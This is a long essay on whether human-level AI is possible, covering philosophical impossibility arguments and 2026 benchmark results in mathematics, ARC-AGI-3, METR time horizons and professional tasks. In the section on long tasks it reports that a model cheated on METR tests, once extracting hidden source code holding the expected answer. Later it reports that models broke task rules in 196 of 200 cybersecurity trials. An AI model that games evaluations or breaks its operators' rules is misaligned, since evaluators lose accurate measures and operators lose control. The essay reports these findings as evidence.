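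Landgrebe and Smith call human-level AI "impossible", but their support for the third premise is weaker than that. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual-motion machine, which would violate the conservation of energy, but they name no law that human-level AI would violate. Rapaport contrasts their case with the halting problem, where Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They show that known mathematics can't model complex systems well enough, then argue that better methods would require a discovery greater than calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such a discovery would never come. Rapaport answers that nobody could have imagined calculus before its invention either.

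He also thinks they set the standard too high. They want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do. They argue that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a machine to respond well in any conversation. But people learn to talk from far less than complete data, and they get by with a partial picture of the world. Any useful model leaves things out, because a mind that tried to take in everything couldn't act.

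Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith support, at best, the much narrower conclusion that neural networks trained on statistics won't reach human-level AI by themselves. He finds that plausible, since he thinks language models only appear to understand and plan. But the objection applies to only one method, which he expects researchers to combine with others.

### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

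In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues don't dispute that thinking is computation. They accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists and might run quickly, but deny that anyone can find it by learning from data. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and argue that most predictions of AI wrongly assume that what is possible in principle will be built.

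They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she wants from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. Formally, the program must satisfy:

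Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the longest description of a situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, a reply picked at random has a 1% chance of being human-like, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

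Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this easy-looking task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, the length of the input. When *n* goes from 10 to 100, *n*³ grows from a thousand to a million, while 2ⁿ grows from about a thousand to about 10³⁰.

Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of ones and zeros, each with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is intractable, given standard assumptions. The proof then goes:

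1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the strings as situations and the yes-or-no answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it learns on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

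Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human but goes wrong in a vast number of situations. They add that building a mind one ability at a time won't help, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the error in step 2. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives it strings and answers that may have nothing to do with people. They could come from almost any process a computer can run quickly, including a code designed to be unbreakable. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to work "regardless of the distribution". So they have shown that no fast method can learn *every* pattern, which computer scientists have known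 since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by substituting other tasks for human behaviour. The same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to label the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks learned to do more than ten years ago, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Like these tasks, human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method that suits the structure can succeed where a blind search would fail. Designers of image-recognition networks took advantage of this by building in assumptions about the structure of pictures.

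One possible defense of the proof is that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including one that produces an unlearnable pattern. Guerzhoy answers that the pattern may become easy to learn if the data includes the intermediate steps. If the data leaves them out, the task may be impossible but also pointless, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key.

Guerzhoy is right that the theorem, as it stands, doesn't apply to human behaviour. But he hasn't shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't claim to have. Anyone trying to repair the proof or refute its conclusion would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

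### Why brains don't refute the proof

The existence of brains does not refute the proof. A brain shows only that a system with human behaviour can exist and run fast enough to be useful, and van Rooij and colleagues accept both points. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the assumption, common among cognitive scientists, that human thinking must be tractable because brains have limited time to think. But finding a system with human behaviour is a different problem from running one, and can be harder.

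Children don't refute the proof either, because they start with brains that evolution has prepared for learning. Evolution did produce the human brain, but this took hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals, and the process didn't involve matching examples of human behaviour.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that the existence of brains still counts against claims that producing creatures that use language is intractable, since physical processes on Earth produced them. If it is intractable, he says, then either something extremely unlikely happened here or most computer scientists are wrong about P and NP. They believe, without proof, that some problems whose answers are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt this belief than accept that something so unlikely happened.

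He doesn't consider that a problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable at the one size that matters, since intractability concerns how fast the difficulty grows with the problem's size. The luck is also less puzzling than it looks because, as he mentions, it may reflect an observation selection effect. The existence of brains is some evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim that minds are intractable to find.

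### Objections to language models

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts objections to language models by the kind of limit they allege. Fodor, for instance, worried about the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of our beliefs to change after an event without checking them all. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. The next year, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together bits of text without regard to meaning.

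| Alleged limit | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce it | Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem |
| Complexity | A computer could, but it would take far too long | Fodor's frame problem |
| Learnability | A suitable program exists, but no model can learn it from a feasible amount of data | The proof by van Rooij and colleagues |
| Capacity | Language models are too simple to represent it | Stochastic parrots |
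| Category error | It isn't computation at all | Bender and Koller on meaning |

The frame problem may well be intractable if we want a perfect solution, but people don't solve it perfectly either. We often forget to update our beliefs.

The parrot comparison fits older programs better. An n-gram model predicts each word by counting which words have followed the previous few. It can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because the digits it needs may lie too far back. Large neural networks can represent a much wider range of procedures, so the question is whether they learn the right ones from their data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of objections reduce to this question when stated precisely. They include AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack an internal model of the world. Such objections may be correct, but they concern one kind of system, and experiments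 can test them.

### If the brain isn't a computer

Chalmers has a general reply to arguments that thinking is not computation. If Penrose is right that neurons use some physical process no computer can simulate, the brain would still be a mechanism made of parts that obey laws, and people might learn to build another mechanism that uses the same process. That mechanism would be artificial and intelligent, though we might not call it a computer. The same reply applies to Searle's view that minds depend on biological causes.

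This preserves the claim that technology could replicate the mind, but makes it much harder to predict when. If intelligence requires a special physical process, most of what computer engineers have built in seventy years may be irrelevant. If it requires living tissue, AI belongs with unsolved problems such as the synthetic cell and the artificial liver. Any forecast that relies on faster chips assumes that ordinary computation is enough.

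### Reasons to think the mind is an easier case

The mind could also differ from earlier cases in ways that make it easier to replicate. The oldest argument for this is that thinking is information processing, which is what computers do. In a 1963 statement quoted by Van Rooij and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that computers can carry out any information process that scientists manage to explain. A programmer only has to produce the right symbols, while fusion researchers have to contain a plasma and designers of artificial hearts have to protect living blood.

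Van Rooij and colleagues give sorting a list as an example of a task for which the material doesn't matter. Many different procedures will sort a list, and a brain, a computer, a set of water pipes or a group of people can carry them out. They object only to the conclusion that the right procedure must be easy to find. That objection is sound, because Feigenbaum and Feldman's claim applies to processes that somebody has already explained, and much of human thought is still unexplained. Machine learning gets around the problem by finding procedures that nobody can explain, which Feigenbaum and Feldman did not foresee.

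A trained neural network is also unusually cheap to copy because it is a file, whereas every dialysis machine costs money to build. A neural network of a trillion one-byte numbers takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. Easy copying doesn't make the first success come any sooner, but it should shorten the wait between a demonstration and practical use, which has been long for artificial hearts. The main remaining cost is the chips and electricity for running each copy.

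AI developers have another advantage over the inventors of aircraft. People have written down an enormous number of answers, arguments, corrections and worked solutions, and developers can train a network on them. However, Van Rooij and colleagues point out that text from the internet lacks the context in which somebody wrote it, and that developers are running short of good data. Many skills are also never written down, such as a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong. Programs can do without human examples where they can check their own results. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing only against itself. But there is no simple rule a program can use to check whether it has written a good novel.

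Finally, AI can help to design its successors, which aeroplanes could not do. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". The writer Ramez Naam objects that the difficulty of designing minds may grow faster than the intelligence of the designers. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam supposes that the difficulty grows with the square of the new mind's intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

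That figure contradicts his own example. If a team with an intelligence of 1 built an AI of 2, the team solved a problem of difficulty 2² = 4. An AI twice as able should manage a difficulty of 8, which gives its successor an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8, 40% *more* than its own. The next would reach about 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. Naam is still right that there would be no explosion under his assumption, but each machine would improve on the last. His objection also concerns what happens after machines overtake people. To help bring about human-level AI, a program only has to speed up some of the work, such as writing code or running experiments.

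### No agreed measure of intelligence

A deeper problem with Naam's calculation is that intelligence has no unit of measurement, so nobody knows what an intelligence of 2 would be. Inventors of flying machines could measure how far their machines flew and how much they carried, and anyone at Kitty Hawk could see that the Flyer had left the ground. Fusion researchers can compare the energy that comes out with the energy that went in.

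An IQ score only ranks a person among other people of the same age, so it isn't an absolute measure of intelligence. It is useful because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Machines don't follow this pattern. The computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was built only to play chess.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that would apply to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine:

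intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is how well the agent does in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that could generate that environment, so simple environments count more. The definition is precise, but nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K in every case. The ranking also changes with the programming language we use to measure length.

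Without a measure, people on both sides can protect their claims from the evidence. Supporters of the argument from nature can always say "not yet". Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not "testing it critically enough", a reply that could be used to dismiss any success. Guerzhoy expects that if a machine reaches human-level language, somebody will demonstrate it before anyone can prove that it is human-level. We can still compare a machine's work with a person's, one kind of work at a time, as an employer would.

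## Which human abilities machines match in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could beat most experts at problems whose answers a computer can check. They were much less reliable at work that needs judgement and at physical work in unfamiliar places. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the systems, so it matters who ran each test.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the most difficult set. A program checks only the final answer, so a system can score well without writing a proof that a mathematician would accept.

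Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the benchmark's math problems in 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model the company released that September.

Ability probably rose less steeply than these scores did. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 48 problems to 43. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, and each error made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect system would have scored about 58% on the old set. GPT-5.4 Pro may therefore have been better than its score of 38% indicates.

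OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 original problems, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had withheld.

Epoch AI has also started to collect unsolved problems in *FrontierMath*. Contributors guess how long the most suitable mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each one, and their answers range from about a week to ten years. OpenAI says its models have already settled some open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known question about networks.

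### One model with two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI systems learn something new. The test consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

To compare machines with people, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the human baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that takes many extra actions through trial and error therefore gets a low score even if it finishes the game.

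OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised the history when it grew too long. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter harness cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run with the Standard harness.

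OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again from scratch after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

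The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

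ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people.

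The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time people take as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds this by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

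chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The number k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. It had too few very long tasks. Suppose a test includes only ten tasks of about 16 hours. If a model completes five of them, its horizon is 16 hours. If it completes seven, the formula with k = 1 gives 37 hours, so two lucky runs would more than double the result. If it completes all ten, we can't tell from the results at what task length its success rate would fall to half.

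Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs that involved cheating.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The title of METR's own account, by Kinniment and colleagues, is a fair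 summary: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

### AI's share of AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out a task by themselves, succeed at its own research work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are self-reported, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved.

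By these figures, OpenAI's agents reach a 50% success rate only on tasks of roughly two or three hours, far below the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. The two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a gap this large supports his argument.

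Success also varies widely with the kind of work:

| Research task at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents contributed less to the ideas. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher, however, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

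METR has also used Anthropic's internal data to study the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

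METR's review is more independent than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's publicly released models. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

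### Professional work and reliability

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long tasks in eleven fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. Agents have up to eight hours for each task and work in a realistic setting. A finance task, for example, may require finding the necessary information among thousands of files.

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent in a new test of AI agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

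These results probably somewhat understate what AI can do. Safety filters stopped some models from doing work in cybersecurity and biology, and SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-6 Astra would rank first if the affected fields were left out. The tasks also came from start-ups that have a reason to show that models need more training data, because they sell it to AI companies. There is no human score on the same tasks, so we can't tell how far the agents fall short of a professional.

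A system that solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 but no legal task in GDPx is uneven in a way that few people are. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain errors that take a person a long time to fix.

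Agents don't always follow instructions, either. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx, a model broke at least one of the task's rules. An employer might be more willing to accept a lower success rate from an agent that stops and asks for help than from one that breaks rules to finish.

### Hands and household work

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought for much less time.

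How long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, as the *New York Times*'s mistaken 1903 prediction about flight showed. A shortage of data may better explain why machines lag at physical tasks, since very little text describes how firmly to grip a wet glass.

Robots do best where the surroundings change little. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate, a line that handles 1,000 parts a day would have 40 errors to correct. The report gives no figure for human workers.

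Homes are harder for robots, because every kitchen is different and may contain objects a robot has never handled. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it couldn't yet do. Success rates for these robots are difficult to compare, because each company chooses the chores and rooms for its own tests.

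A physically clumsy machine can still count as human-level AI if the term refers to intellectual work. Clumsiness matters if the definition includes all jobs, because surgeons, electricians and cooks use their hands as well as their judgement.

### Learning from little data

A common objection is that machines need far more experience than people to learn the same skill. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar used more than 2,500 times as much.

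The comparison is fair for that program, although the person also had a brain that evolution had prepared for learning. But AlphaStar dates from 2019 and started with no knowledge of anything except StarCraft. Astra, which had already learned a great deal before it saw ARC-AGI-3, needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Evidently, a system that needed an immense amount of training can then learn a simple new game quickly.

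ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a model can learn a profession that way. Many professional skills depend on situations that nobody records. The post gives the example of psychotherapy, where even students get to watch few sessions because of privacy.

### Learning after training

Developers usually stop changing the connections in a neural network before they release it. A model can use what it reads during a task, but it doesn't normally keep learning from experience as a new employee does over the first few months of a job. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that the results of AlphaStar, a program that plays the game, stopped improving because it kept facing the same few opponents, who learned its weaknesses while it learned nothing about theirs.

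Written notes and summaries can partly make up for this. Astra's two scores show how much they help during a game, but a game is short. A nurse who has spent a year on a ward knows things about its patients, equipment and doctors that would be hard to write down. Testing this ability would require giving a model the same job for months and measuring whether it improved as much as a person.

### Which objections have lasted

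Several sceptical arguments from 2025 relied on tests or failures that AI has since overcome. In spring 2025, the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and sceptics took this as a sign that language models couldn't reason about anything new. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive and tests a wider range of abilities, have greatly weakened that argument.

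*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. If OpenAI's account of its mathematical results is right, that is no longer true.

Other objections never depended on a particular score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. The low scores on GDPx are consistent with the claim about unreliability, and Astra's behaviour offers some support for the claim about symbols. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it built its own map readers, planners and search programs for the games, and for one maze it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards. Marcus could reasonably say that this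 combines neural networks with symbols, although the network wrote the symbolic part itself.

Yann LeCun objects that language models lack a model of the physical world that would let them predict the effects of their actions. Astra built compact models of the games it played, recording where objects were and how they interacted. But those games take place on a small grid with fixed rules, and LeCun is concerned with the continuous, unpredictable world that robots face. A robot that worked reliably in unfamiliar homes would be much stronger evidence against his objection than another high score in mathematics.

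### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026), four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics argue that it does. They approach the question with the kind of evidence we use to judge people. We never see inside another person's mind, so we infer their intelligence from conversation, exams and work.

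They divide this evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises for the University of California:

1. The Turing-test tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

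They say leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary because very few people reach it. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

The argument in the *Nature* article has an important gap, because exam results are weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. Human abilities tend to go together, but machines' abilities don't. The low GDPx scores, published after the article, cast doubt on whether models have reached the practical part of the second tier.

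*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, mainly objects to the question. The philosopher calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. He also thinks the term AGI misleads people because they associate it with science-fiction robots.

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim about earlier models. It compares them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison helps explain how a system can be general and still perform badly. However, engineers could tell from ENIAC's design that it could run any program within the limits of its memory, while nobody can tell from a neural network's design which kinds of work it will be able to do.

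The answer depends on which standard we apply:

| Standard | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert performance in several fields (Chen and colleagues) | Met, according to its authors |
| Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Matched in simple games, not shown elsewhere |
| Creating new explanations (Deutsch) | Disputed |
| Doing the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people | Not met |

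The closest thing to a test of Deutsch's standard has come from mathematics. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* in December 2026 that an OpenAI paper may contain new mathematical theory as well as a solution to an existing problem. Critics dispute this because they think the paper should have cited earlier work.

### Demonstration or practical use

Some individual abilities have reached practical use. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's list prices. When 101 of its research staff were asked what they would give up to keep such agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. They work for the company that makes the agents, but they probably wouldn't offer that much if they found them useless. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser.

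Human-level AI as a whole is not in practical use, and no one has demonstrated it under the definition that requires the full range of intellectual work. Its position is closest to that of the artificial liver, where machines do some of the organ's jobs but cannot replace it. AI has the advantage that the same model can write code, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, and a new version often improves at many tasks together, whereas a better blood filter does not help a machine make bile.

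Progress doesn't always extend to every kind of work. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading model in December 2026, more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. A system would convincingly match human versatility if an employer could move it from one intellectual job to another with no more training and supervision than a capable person would need.
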